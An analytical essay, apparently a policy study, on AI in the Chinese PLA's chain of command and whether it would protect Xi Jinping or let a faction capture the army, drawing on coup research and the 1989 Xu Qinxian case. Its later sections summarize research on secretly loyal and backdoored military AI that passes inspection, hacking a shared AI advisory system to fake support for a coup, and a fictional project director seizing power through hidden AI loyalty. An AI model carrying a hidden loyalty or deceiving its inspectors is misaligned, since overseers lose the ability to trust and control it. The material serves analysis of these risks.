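| Track | Headquarters watches the target live | Drones pass the target to one another |
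| Select | Headquarters allocates scarce missiles and rules out politically sensitive targets | Local software matches the target to a nearby weapon |
| Engage | The chairman or an officer at the command center approves each strike | The unit's commander approves, or sets limits within which the software may fire |
| Assess | Headquarters decides whether to strike again | The unit decides from its own video |

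Approval to fire is the most politically important step and technically the easiest to move to Beijing, since it takes only a short message and a change in who has permission to send it. The earlier steps are harder to move because they involve large amounts of video and sensor data, which may have to travel over networks that an enemy is jamming.

### The AI commander in the laboratory

The best-known Chinese experiment with AI at the top of the chain of command dates from 2024. Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* describes a "virtual commander" at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang. A team led by senior engineer Jia Chenxing modeled it on human commanders, including their experience, personality and flaws. It had supreme command in computer war games involving every branch of the PLA.

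The team built the AI commander because large war games need someone to play the top commander and react to surprises, but the PLA has few senior commanders, and they are rarely free. A longer copy of the story, casawi.eu's *World's First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*, quotes the researchers' complaint that simulations gave poor results because of this shortage. The AI filled this role and, inside the laboratory, made its decisions without human interference.

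Outside the laboratory it had no authority. Chen connected this to the rule that the Party commands the gun. The project was therefore weak evidence that China planned to hand command to a machine. More recent work has mostly been on assistants for human commanders, and much of it uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

### Chinese language models in the army's requests

The CSET study covers requests only up to the end of 2024, and interest in language models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, grew quickly after that. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA procurement documents over about six months that explicitly called for tools built on DeepSeek's models. They acknowledge that this is a small number on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Reuters, in a story in The Jerusalem Post the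 same month, counted a dozen PLA tenders in 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba.

These models suit an army because their developers publish the weights, the numerical values a model learns in training. The PLA can download a model and run it on a closed network without sending anything to the company that made it. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the PLA asked for this in May 2026 for a project that required DeepSeek, Qwen and two other Chinese model families to work entirely on an internal military network. Staff would use them to develop software and AI agents.

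Some of the requests concern command directly. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, identifies a request for a DeepSeek-based system to command a cluster of unmanned vehicles. In August 2025 another PLA unit wanted DeepSeek to translate, answer questions, write documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support development work with Qwen and DeepSeek.

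The January notice comes from a joint investigation that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published with the House select committee on China. The committees' Republican chairmen want to restrict Chinese models in the United States, which gives them a reason to emphasize military uses. However, IANS notes that the committees found no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The notice does not identify the headquarters that would use the finished system, which could be the Joint Operations Command Center or a much lower unit.

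Chinese military researchers have doubts about the models themselves. Cheung and Lau describe papers finding that DeepSeek's R1 model is too large for small autonomous platforms, while its more compact V3 sometimes gives unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Evaluators also complained of fluctuating delays and of tests with too few cases to support firm conclusions. The papers assessed 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. But an assistant that sometimes recommends too many targets could still be dangerous if its user has only seconds to object.

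### Requested, tested and fielded

News reports often blur the difference between a system the PLA wants and one it uses. For example, CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) says the PLA has "reportedly deployed" a battalion-level assistant from the National University of Defense Technology, but the article's evidence is a March 2026 research paper that described a simulated beach landing. The assistant used a language model to sort battlefield reports, point out the most serious dangers and identify what the commander still did not know.

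The researchers compared the system with five military experts who had an average of 12 years of service. CW Pakistan reports that it let the command team act 43 percent faster than before and recalled important data with over 90 percent accuracy despite simulated jamming. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* instead compares its speed with that of experienced commanders, and describes the PLA as still testing it. That description of its status fits the evidence better, because although the paper reportedly says the team had built the system into a command platform that can support a battalion, this does not mean that any battalion uses it. A comparison with five experts in one scenario is also too small to predict how the system would perform in a real landing.

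Norinco's strike system is further along, because the PLA has used it in an exercise with real drones. The exercise was still a test, and Defense One does not report any unit receiving the system for regular service.

Winning a contract does not guarantee a working product. Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that sells AI hardware, won one of the largest contracts in Cheung and Lau's research. In February 2026 the PLA banned the company from military procurement for a year for falsifying bid documents, according to QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), a repost of an article from The Diplomat.

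The clearest evidence of AI in everyday use comes from training. Zhang, Li and Mao (2026) visited a Rocket Force brigade for *用好AI为战斗力赋能，"虚拟战场"越来越接近实战*, a PLA Daily report from October. The brigade had used AI to upgrade its simulator. The simulator copies the positions of real troops and equipment into a virtual battlefield, where they face an AI-controlled enemy. It then analyzes the data and shows which crews reacted slowly and where coordination failed. Instructors used to score crews partly on impressions. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* also says PLA personnel already use AI to simulate battlefields and model enemy behavior.

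PLA Daily has an interest in making the brigade look modern, so its report is better evidence that the simulator exists than that it improves training. The scoring is relevant to control of the army because, if Beijing received the data, it would have a record of a unit's weaknesses that did not depend on what its commander chose to report. The article does not say that the data goes to Beijing, and mentions only a screen in the brigade's own training center.

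Some new weapons in service also share targeting data, which AI tools would need. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) notes that two Type 055 destroyers, the *Dongguan* and the *Anqing*, have joined the Eastern Theater Command, and that official coverage emphasized their ability to share this data. But data sharing is informatization, and does not by itself show that AI is choosing or ranking targets.

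There is no comparable public account of an AI decision support system in routine use at a theater command or the Joint Operations Command Center. The PLA would have good reason to keep one secret, so this is only weak evidence that none exists. But military writers still discuss such systems mostly as a goal. In August 2026 InternetUA's *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg story, reported that the head of a PLA engineering university wanted algorithms to draw up the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the US-based National Bureau of Asian Research, lists bias, unreliability, political risk and a shortage of trustworthy data and skilled people as major obstacles. Most likely, the PLA uses AI regularly in training and some support work, is testing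 it for tactical command, and has adopted it less at the highest levels of command.

### Why the same tools can centralize command or spread it

A leader who wanted to direct a war personally used to need an enormous staff to collect reports, update maps and turn decisions into orders. AI can reduce that staff. According to CSET, an American army corps used software called the Maven Smart System to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. If the PLA achieved anything similar, a small office in Beijing could follow many more operations than it can now, and step in when a commander did something the chairman disliked.

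The same software could make a small unit more independent. A battalion commander with an AI assistant might be able to do intelligence work and planning that once required a brigade or theater staff. The PLA is also giving front-line units better information. The U.S. Army War College's *New Tanks Mark PLA Army's Integration of System Warfare* describes the new ZTZ-99B tank as a node that processes and shares information in a wider battlefield network. The crew could use that information to act on their own, or a distant headquarters could use it to tell them where to drive.

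Which of these happens depends mainly on who sees the combined picture and who has permission to act on it. These are organizational decisions, and the software can support either arrangement. The system for controlling more than 80 aircraft would give a few people control, but they could be at a theater headquarters or in a forward unit. The people who run the networks would also have some influence, since they would have to set up the permissions.

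War would push some decisions down to lower levels of command. A mobile launcher may move before Beijing can answer a request to strike it, and the enemy may cut communications with Beijing. Cheung and Lau found Chinese researchers interested in running models on drones and at forward fire-control posts because the models could keep working there when communications failed. Xi could personally approve a strike on an American aircraft carrier, but he would not have time to approve every strike in a large war.

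Politics in the PLA, however, favors centralization. Faster networks would make it easier for nervous officers to refer questions upward. A chairman who has just removed his most senior generals may also hesitate to give their former subordinates more freedom. In peacetime, when officers have time to wait for answers and the networks are intact, the PLA could centralize a great deal before learning how much of the arrangement would still work in a war.

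AI could also let Beijing set the rules centrally while units act on their own. Beijing would decide in advance which kinds of target a unit may attack, where, and how certain it must be, and engineers would write these limits into the software. The unit could then fire without asking, even with its connection cut. Every strike would still have Beijing's approval, but the leadership would have given it days or months earlier, when the settings were approved.

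## The case that centralized AI command makes capture by a faction harder

If engineers can write Beijing's limits on targets into a weapon, they can also write in a rule that the weapon works only with the chairman's authorization. A general who wanted to turn his units against the chairman would then need more than the obedience of his officers. On this view, adding AI to a chain of command that ends in one person protects that person. The argument draws on Party rules, studies of coups and research on AI and political power, and it has four premises:

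1. To capture the army, a faction needs commanders who can move troops without the chairman.
2. Central approval and shared data make unauthorized movement visible in Beijing.
3. AI lets the chairman see and direct units without relying on vice chairmen or the chief of the joint staff.
4. Automated forces do not bargain, defect or refuse.

Party doctrine supports much of this argument, but it covers rules and headquarters, not AI. The approval and reporting rules, part of what Snape translates as "a closed circuit" of mechanisms to enforce the chairman's authority, support the first two premises, and the shorter chain of command supports the third. The claim that software will strengthen these arrangements is mostly an inference by outsiders. The claim about automated forces is too, and it draws mostly on *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report on how a small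 group could use AI to seize power.

### Why plotters need troops that move

In Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a military coup as a coordination problem. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most will back whoever they expect to win. Normally they expect the government to win, because they assume their colleagues will defend it, even those who privately dislike it.

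Plotters have to replace that expectation. They seize a radio station and important buildings, announce that the senior generals support them, and count on everyone else's silence to make this look true. Sometimes they call the top commanders together, declare that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anybody objects.

A coup can take very few soldiers. Davidson and colleagues mention one by 60 troops in Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967 and one by ten in Ghana in 1981. But somebody still has to order those soldiers out of their barracks. In the PLA, a commander who did so without Xi's approval would already be breaking the rules, and so would every officer who helped. The plotters could ask those officers openly, but that would alert people who might report them. They could instead forge Xi's approval, but that is harder if software checks where each order came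 from.

The argument about troop movements applies better to a coup than to the kind of capture the PLA has experienced. Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou did not need to move troops, so a rule restricting troop movements would not have hindered them. The rules on appointments and documents might have, but only if Hu Jintao had been willing to withhold his signature.

The approval rule could also stop loyal troops from responding to a coup. Davidson tells Filan that plotters might need only 10 percent of a country's military AI systems, provided the other 90 percent defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. Human troops who may not move without one man's approval could behave in much the same way. If plotters cut Xi off from his headquarters, a loyal theater commander who marched to free him would be breaking the same rule as the plotters. Xi could give a guard unit permission in advance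 to act without him, but its commander would then be the kind of officer a faction needs, which recreates the guardianship dilemma on a smaller scale.

### What Beijing could see, and what it could stop

Suppose that every vehicle and ammunition store in a large army formation reported its status to a central system that also held every approved order. When a column left its base, the software would look for an order covering the move and, if it found none, alert the command center without waiting for a report from the officers who had sent the column out. This system is hypothetical, but the cameras and license plate readers that the PLA wants for its bases could supply some of the data.

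A centralized AI command system would be most useful for exposing how little support a coup has when its plotters depend on appearing to have more. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how AI could contribute to a failure of civilian control, draws on Singh for the narrow point that visible signs of control, and the support units expect from others, influence whether units comply. A chairman who could see that only two regiments had moved could tell every theater commander so before the plotters could broadcast a claim to be in control. Officers who might have joined the coup because it seemed to be winning would then know that most of the army had not moved.

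But Beijing can see a column of troops moving and still be unable to stop it. Somebody has to read the alert, believe it and send another unit to block the road, and that unit's commander then has to choose a side. The plotters may have a cover story, such as an exercise. An accomplice in the command center may even have put a valid-looking order in the system, in which case the software matches the movement to the order and raises no alarm.

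Plotters could also use the shared picture to bluff. In one scenario in Davidson and colleagues' report, a group of officers hacks an AI advice system that most of the military uses. They then use it to tell all personnel at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Both this hypothetical scenario and the argument for greater security assume that officers believe the information they get from the central system. Shared data therefore protects the chairman well against a rebellious commander in the provinces, but much less well against people who can change what the system displays.

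### Doing without the vice chairmen

An AI system that could read thousands of unit reports, compare them with satellite images and open sources, and answer the chairman's questions would have made Hu less dependent on Guo and Xu Caihou. It could also have taken over some of the work that made the two men powerful. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence over institutions that no longer need them, explains that governments would find AI officials attractive because, if the government can control them, they do not build independent power bases, take bribes or challenge authority out of personal conviction. Such a system could, for example, rank colonels for promotion without taking bribes from them.

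The people around the program might still favor a faction. Officers would write many of the evaluations it used, and somebody would choose what it rewarded. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes the general problem by drawing on the political scientist Milan Svolik, who explained why rulers both need and fear the institutions that use force for them. AI changes this problem by making the state more capable while making the ruler dependent on the systems and their providers.

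If a faction would find the army harder to capture now than in Hu's time, Xi's purges probably explain more of the difference than AI does. Xi has already used investigators to remove most of the officers who stood between him and the troops. Wu (2026) reports in *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* that the purges left the Politburo without a PLA representative until October 2026. Lower down, new generals have taken over key commands, but observers quoted in CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) think that acting or unconfirmed officers fill many other senior posts. An acting commander has had little time to build a following and is still hoping for Xi's confirmation.

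With so few experienced officers near him, Xi has more reason to want to use AI to follow what is going on, and fewer people who could tell him when the AI is wrong.

### Singular loyalty

The most ambitious part of the argument concerns forces that need no soldiers. Davidson and colleagues observe that even dictators need people to carry weapons, run offices and keep the economy working, and any of these people may refuse. Advanced AI could remove this constraint by replacing them with systems that are "singularly loyal", meaning that they obey one person or a small group even against the law or the institution they serve. This loyalty can be open, unlike a secret loyalty, which a system hides from the institution that uses it.

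The report gives three reasons why a military might adopt such systems despite the danger. A head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces and so has a respectable reason to demand obedience. It is hard to specify when a machine should refuse an order, especially if different authorities disagree about what is legal. And in a crisis, a government may deploy weapons before anyone has settled these questions. In one example, engineers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without saying which comes first. In some situations the robots then carry out illegal orders that could enable a coup.

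Davidson and colleagues mainly worry that leaders will use loyal machines to seize power illegitimately, including in established democracies. They say the danger exists under any political system, although most of their remedies are meant for democracies. The argument about China is that the same loyalty would protect a ruler from factions, because a machine that obeys the ruler when soldiers would refuse should also obey the ruler when a faction asks it to change sides. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a dictator could build a police force and army of drones and robots, use them to put down uprisings and become harder to remove.

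China would also have fewer legal obstacles to building an AI-enabled force that answers to one leader. Davidson and colleagues expect democracies to face pressure to make military AI follow the law and ethical norms as well as the leader's instructions. In China, the constitution and the Party charter put the chairman in charge. Engineers who designed a drone to obey the chairman above every other officer could reasonably say that they were applying the chairman responsibility system. Under that system, Xi commands on the Party's behalf and is not owed loyalty as a private person, but a machine might be unable to distinguish his personal orders from those he gives for the Party.

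Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways security forces can check rulers. They can overthrow a government that mistreats them or the people they come from, or stand aside while others overthrow it. They can also refuse particular orders, as whole organizations or as individuals. Automation weakens both checks. This helps the chairman, since a faction would have fewer armed people to recruit.

China's leaders have not made this argument in public, and the idea that Beijing wants machines because they cannot disobey comes from outside its official statements. Xi told the 2022 Party congress that the PLA should speed up development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces", according to the translator's note to Zhang (2024), *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*. That article belongs to a series that explained intelligent warfare to naval personnel,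 so the stated purpose was fighting other countries. The official position is also that humans should make the decisions. The army's newspaper, as Lim documents, insists on human commanders, and in March 2026 Jiang Bin, a defense ministry spokesman, responded to a question about American military AI by warning against letting algorithms hold power over life and death. These statements may be sincere, or they may be meant to reassure officers who fear for their jobs and to embarrass Washington.

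### The general who would not lead

The hardest test of this idea is a case where an officer did refuse orders. On 17 May 1989, after students had occupied Tiananmen Square for weeks, Deng, then the commission's chairman, decided on martial law at a meeting in his home. The next day Xu Qinxian (not the later vice chairman Xu Caihou), commander of the elite 38th Group Army, was in a Beijing hospital with kidney stones. His superiors called him to the headquarters of the Beijing Military Region and told him to bring his troops into the capital.

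A six-hour video of Xu's secret trial appeared online in November 2025. The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025) reported that historians of the protests saw no reason to doubt that the video was genuine. Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the hearing to 17 March 1990. Xu had been ordered to provide about 15,000 armed men, part of an initial force of 50,000. He said the protests needed a political solution, and that his superiors had appointed him and could dismiss him. One general who was there recalled that the room went silent for about a minute.

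According to the indictment, translated in Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025), Xu also said the legislature's standing committee and the government should discuss such a decision, and that the order should come from the state and not simply from the Party. Xu disputed parts of this at his trial. Torigian (2026), in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*, thinks Xu did bring up the legislature but probably did not deny that the Party commanded the army. The prosecutors had reason to exaggerate, because in 1989 the leadership feared losing control of the legislature.

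Xu's next actions complicate his image as a hero. He went to the duty room and passed the order to the 38th's political commissar over a secure telephone, adding that he could not command the operation himself. The next day his fellow officers persuaded him to lead them, and he began giving instructions on how to prepare. But Yang Shangkun, a vice chairman of the commission, had decided the night before to remove him. According to the indictment, Xu never told the military region's leaders he would carry out the order. That may also be true, since he seems to have told only his own colleagues. The court sentenced him to five years in prison.

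### If Deng had not needed him

A force that took its orders directly from the chairman would have spared Deng this episode, because there would have been no meeting at which a general could object and nobody to telephone. News that something had happened to Xu reached the students almost at once, and Torigian adds that it distracted other commanders from dealing with the protests. The greater danger was that others would follow his example. *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* (Jacobs and Buckley, 2014) described top commanders being called to headquarters to pledge their support. The trial suggests that Xu, and perhaps other generals, instead heard the order individually. The historian Wu Renhua told The New York Times that this may have been meant to stop them from sharing their doubts.

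Wu's explanation fits Singh's account of coups. A general with doubts will probably obey if he thinks he is the only doubter, but he may not if he knows that ten others share his doubts. The leadership had to manage what its commanders knew about one another, and machines would have made this unnecessary.

It is less clear that they would have changed the outcome. The 38th set out for Beijing without Xu on 20 May, and residents crowded the streets and stopped it. Two weeks later, under a new commander, it shot its way into the city. Xu had argued in his own defense that the soldiers served the Party, not him, and would enforce martial law whether or not he led them. He was largely right, and the residents delayed the army more than he did. A column of armed robots might not have stopped for a crowd on the first day. The killing could then have started two weeks earlier, before the retired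 generals and others who opposed force had much time to argue against it.

Xu refused an order, but he made no attempt to use the 38th against Deng, and he lost his command within about a day. His case is good evidence that a chairman could gain from troops who cannot refuse, but refusal is a different problem from capture by a faction. An officer like Xu might even get in a faction's way. He wanted more of the leadership to review the order. At his trial he agreed that he had said a written order would be better, explaining that he had a poor memory and that mistakes would otherwise be hard to investigate. People trying to use the army in an absent chairman's name would not welcome such requests. Davidson and colleagues cite Singh for the finding that soldiers often refuse to take part in coups, so replacing those soldiers with AI would remove one of the chairman's own defenses.

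Xi's view of 1989 suggests that he would accept the trade. Torigian quotes him telling officers in Beijing that "not a single soldier was swayed by the enemy" that spring, a claim that leaves out Xu. Torigian argues that Xi most fears that the army will hesitate in an emergency, and asks whether it would be as ready to kill for Xi, who lacks Deng's standing as a revolutionary leader. Other countries may have reason to hope that some hesitation survives. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country might want its adversaries to keep people in control of their weapons, and raises the question of whether military AI can leave room for human disobedience.

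### How far away such forces are

No system the PLA is known to have could replace the 38th Group Army. The PLA's decision support systems advise people, and its drones need crews to launch, arm and repair them. Those crews can still resist an order in small ways, such as by leaving a battery uncharged. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the risks they described required AI far more capable than any that existed then, and that the danger from loyal machines also depended on armed forces deploying them. AI has improved a great deal since, but armies change their equipment and habits more slowly than companies release models.

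However, the PLA would not have to automate everything. A few dozen soldiers have sometimes been enough to overthrow a government, so a small automated force might be enough to protect one. The report mentions that a head of state could abuse military purchasing to build a personal guard. Xi could place such a guard around the leadership compound and the command center long before robots replaced infantry on the coast facing Taiwan. The guard would only have to hold out until loyal units arrived. This is the most plausible way for automated forces to make the chairman safer in the near future, though the guard would still need technicians he trusted.

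### Protection for whoever holds the office

Machines built to obey the chairman need a way to identify him. If they do so by his office, or by a set of codes that belongs to it, they will obey whoever next holds the office or the codes. This would be an improvement for an orderly succession. A force that obeyed Hu from his first day as chairman would have left Guo and Xu Caihou with much less to control.

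The same force would obey a usurper just as quickly. A faction might pressure an ailing chairman into resigning, or isolate him and issue orders in his name. In a human army, it would have to persuade hundreds of officers to accept the change, and some of them would ask to see the chairman. Automated units would carry out the faction's orders as soon as the credentials were valid. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several ways to take over an automated military, including political subversion, hidden backdoors and instructions inserted by insiders, and notes that the people who do it could already be in power.

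Tying the machines to Xi, for example through his voice or fingerprints, would make this kind of theft harder. It would also leave the army without a commander if he died suddenly, unless someone else could change the settings. A faction would then want to control that person.

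## The case that it concentrates the stakes in a few offices and technical staff

The opposing argument is that centralized AI command would weaken a rebellious general in the provinces, but whoever controls what enters and leaves the single channel of authority would hold much of the chairman's power. Someone who can change the army's settings after the chairman dies may also be able to change them while he is alive. The army's obedience would not protect him, because a faction could supply the army's orders or the facts on which he bases them.

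### Three kinds of hold

The oldest way to gain a hold over the chairman is to control what he sees. Suppose a program condenses several thousand unit reports into two pages for Xi each morning. The staff who decide what it treats as important could play down one general's failures and play up another's without writing anything false. Xi might then dismiss the wrong general, and no check on the order would find a problem, because he did issue it. This method works slowly, though, and Xi may still hear a different account from a theater commander or an old friend.

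Control over how orders are sent works faster. In a networked army, software could authenticate an order by checking the sender's credentials against a list of who may order what. The people who maintain the list could delay a real order or make a false one look genuine. Xi would normally find out soon, but if he were ill or cut off for a day, the interference might succeed before he could stop it.

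Such a list would need constant upkeep, and formal titles would be a poor guide to what was on it. Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli lost their state posts in August 2026 but had not formally or publicly lost their Party posts (The Express Tribune, 2026). Both men had been under investigation since January, so somebody presumably cut off their access to the command system long before August. The staff who did so were surely obeying Xi, but if they obeyed someone else, they could shut out a loyal general just as quickly.

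People who train and update AI systems have a third kind of leverage. They choose the examples a model learns from, set the tests it must pass and release new versions, so they can influence long before a crisis how thousands of machines will behave in it. During the crisis, they may not need to forge an order or hide a report. This leverage requires rare skills, and it gives them little power until the PLA relies on such systems, which its highest headquarters probably do not do yet.

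### The offices on which the chain depends

The PLA publishes so little about who holds which post that outsiders often have to guess. The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) worked out who the new theater commanders were from insignia and seating arrangements at a meeting in Beijing. The people who maintain a server in the capital are much harder to identify than these officers, who would direct China's wars.

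**The CMC General Office** is closest to the chairman. It manages the commission's paperwork and the flow of information to Xi, so it probably also handles the documents that need his signature. Its former director, Lieutenant General Zhong Shaojun, lost his seat in the national legislature in August 2026, in the same update that removed Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. Deputies who lose their seats this way are often under investigation, but we can't tell from the removal what they did. It is unclear from public reporting who runs the office now.

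**The Joint Staff Department** prepares plans and military advice. It lost some power when it stopped overseeing the Joint Operations Command Center, but Xi still needs somebody to tell him whether a plan would work. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists two of the department's former chiefs, Fang Fenghui and Liu Zhenli, among the commission members Xi has purged. *With the promotion of new generals, Xi prioritises internal control* (2026), published in The Strategist by an Australian policy institute, counted only six active full generals in July and identified none of them as the department's chief. An acting or more junior officer was therefore probably in charge.

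**The Information Support Force and the Cyberspace Force** date from April 2024, when Xi broke up the Strategic Support Force. He attended the ceremony in Beijing that established the Information Support Force, as Arthur reported in *China dissolves Strategic Support Force, focused on cyber and space* (2024). That force's name suggests that it builds and runs the networks that carry reports and orders, while the Cyberspace Force presumably attacks enemy networks and helps defend China's own. The PLA has not explained in detail how the two forces divide their duties. General Ju Qiansheng, who once commanded the Strategic Support Force, lost his seat in the legislature on the same day as Zhong.

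The discipline inspection body can remove the people who send orders to troops, though it cannot send orders itself. Zhang Shuguang, its head since July, has spent nearly his whole career there and in its predecessor. When Zhang Shengmin took over the body in 2017, Zhang Shuguang was already running the bureau that handled inspection and supervision. The Strategist calls him the successor to Zhang Shengmin's "discipline inspection network" and takes his promotion as a sign that Xi's priority is internal control.

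The same careers could also pose a risk, because the only general left on the commission is the former superior of the man in charge of investigating generals. If the two men ever shared an interest in misleading Xi, few people would be well placed to expose them, though nothing suggests that either is disloyal. According to NPR (2026), a new commission is expected in the autumn of 2027, and July's promotions could put Zhang Shuguang in line for a seat. His appointment would strengthen the discipline system's position unless Xi also appointed commanders from elsewhere.

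The firms and institutes that build the models are mostly outside the chain of command. They include arms companies such as Norinco, military universities, and the private companies whose language models the PLA adapts. Their leaders answer to several authorities, and the army cannot inspect everything they do. The Strategist mentions reports that investigators may have looked into Yang Wei, chief designer of the J-20 stealth fighter, over alleged corruption, and suggests that such news could shake pilots' confidence in their aircraft. Pilots can test an aircraft by flying it, but a theater commander would find it much harder to tell whether an AI adviser's advice is honest.

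The table compares these bodies by the three kinds of hold. The PLA does not publish its system permissions, so the entries are inferred from what each body does or probably does.

| Body | Over what the chairman sees | Over how orders travel | Over training and updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Office | Strong, through the selection of his papers | Some, through documents awaiting his signature | Little, unless it picks his AI tools |
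| Joint Staff Department | Strong on plans and readiness | Less since the command center moved out | Some, by setting requirements for planning software |
| Information Support Force and Cyberspace Force | Some, because reports cross their networks | Probably the strongest of any body | Some, if they install and secure the software |
| Discipline inspection body | Strong on officers' honesty and loyalty | Indirect, by removing the people in the chain | Little |
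| Firms and institutes | Indirect, through the summaries their models write | Little | Strong |

No public source shows a Chinese office using any of these positions to seize power. Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou are the closest cases, but they exercised power through promotions. It is also unknown how the PLA authenticates an order from Xi, who may install software at the command center, and whether one person can install it alone. Answers to those questions would be more useful than any organization chart. The fall of Zhong and Ju is weak evidence of a struggle over the channel because ordinary corruption would explain it just as well. An indictment accusing a General Office official of hiding reports from Xi would be much stronger evidence.

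Xi has tried to protect the channel by filling the posts around him with people he trusts, but his record is poor. Zhong was his longtime aide. Zhang Youxia's father served alongside Xi's in the 1940s, and Mulvenon cites a PLA officer who called the two sons "sworn brothers" because both had suffered when their fathers were purged. Whether Xi misjudged these men or came to distrust them without good reason, personal trust was not a reliable way to choose who should stand between him and the army.

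### Secret loyalties

Davidson and colleagues describe how someone who controls an AI system's training could give it a secret loyalty. The system would appear to serve an institution while working for someone else, as a spy does. Davidson and colleagues distinguish this from simpler tampering, which makes a system misbehave in a few situations chosen beforehand. A secretly loyal system would pursue its real master's interests even in situations nobody had foreseen.

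"AI-Enabled Coups", published in April 2025, says a secretly loyal AI system would most likely serve an executive at a leading AI project, though it could also serve a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary. At the time, the paper judged that it would be very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing, because this required a great deal of technical work and the deception AI was capable of was easy to discover. It expected this to change once AI did most of the work of building AI, because few people would be watching. A secretly loyal system could then help build its successors and pass the loyalty on. AI has since taken over much more of that work, so the original difficulty is less reassuring than it was.

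This affects when an army has to inspect a model. Military inspectors normally test a product before the military buys it. Davidson and colleagues warn that the crucial moment may come long before that, inside the developer, and that by the time inspectors test the model, it could be trying to pass.

Detection may also improve. Inspectors can observe a model's behavior in a very large number of situations, study its internal activity, and look for traces in its training data. The PLA can keep a full copy of an open-weight model and examine it indefinitely, which gives it an advantage over a customer who can only send questions to a company's servers. But it would usually not have the training data. Inspectors also need AI tools about as good as the developer's. If one supplier is far ahead of the rest, it may be the only organization with the expertise to check its own product.

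Building machines to obey the chairman alone would make this problem worse, because a plotter would only have to change whom they obey. If the machines also had to weigh the law and a Party committee's decision, the plotter would have to corrupt their judgment about all three.

### Exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues use "exclusive access" for a situation in which a few people can use AI that is far more capable than anyone else's at tasks such as planning, persuasion or hacking. A faction with such access could plan around its opponents and find flaws in systems that everyone else thought secure, even if it had never tampered with the army's machines.

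Access to advanced AI could narrow in two ways. The number of leading projects might shrink because costs rise or a government merges them for security. Leaders within a project could also restrict dangerous abilities to a few people and then exempt themselves. Heads of state and military leaders might demand the same exemption on national security grounds. Those with access could conceal how good their AI was.

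One fictional scenario in the report combines these dangers. In 2030 the US government puts all advanced AI development under one project and gives its director, Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. He replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then orders them to build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system. Outside inspectors can't find it because nobody else's AI is good enough. The military buys drones, tanks and communication networks that all serve Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House.

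Reeves has no military rank, and nobody in the story disputes the president's legal right to command, but one day the chain of command stops working. A similar project in China would put its director in a comparable position, whatever authority the Party charter gave the chairman. The scenario assumes AI and armed robots far beyond anything the PLA is known to have, so it is an illustration of a structure rather than a forecast for the next few years.

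In one respect China is less exposed than the scenario suggests, because DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models. Rival offices and the army's own inspectors can all run these models, so no faction has exclusive access to them. This protection would weaken if Chinese companies began to keep their best models to themselves, or if the army trained its own versions on secret data and let only a few people use them.

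### Backdoors, insiders and foreign enemies

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists both the companies that build an automated military and foreign enemies as possible sources of a takeover. A cyberattack on an automated army would be especially attractive to an enemy because it could give the attacker control of the weapons as well as deny them to their owner. A domestic faction and a foreign intelligence service might therefore look for the same weak points. If Beijing discovered tampering during a crisis over Taiwan, it might not know whether to suspect Washington or someone inside its own government or military.

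Scott Veitch, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that authoritarian states control people through threats and appeals to honor and sacrifice, and that neither works on an AI agent. The state cannot jail an agent or force it to confess, and its loyalty is only simulated. Veitch concludes that autonomous AI will make these states less secure in the long run, and that their reliance on an unaccountable security apparatus is a weakness as well as a strength.

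Veitch is writing about AI that escapes everyone's control, not AI captured by a faction, and a simulated loyalty would serve Xi well if it held. But the point about confession also applies to capture. Investigators who dismantled Guo's and Xu's network could question the officers who had paid for promotions. The units misled by a corrupted model would contain no accomplices to question, because their officers would believe they were obeying Xi. Investigators would have to find the few people who had altered the model, or work out from the model itself what they had done.

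### Technicians command no troops

While most of the PLA's fighting power still consists of people, the most serious objection to this argument is that engineers cannot order a regiment out of its barracks, and soldiers would have no reason to obey them.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that control of military AI might allow someone to stop other forces from intervening in a coup, even if that person could not command them. The technicians in a plot would not have to lead an army if they could keep loyal headquarters confused or silent for long enough.

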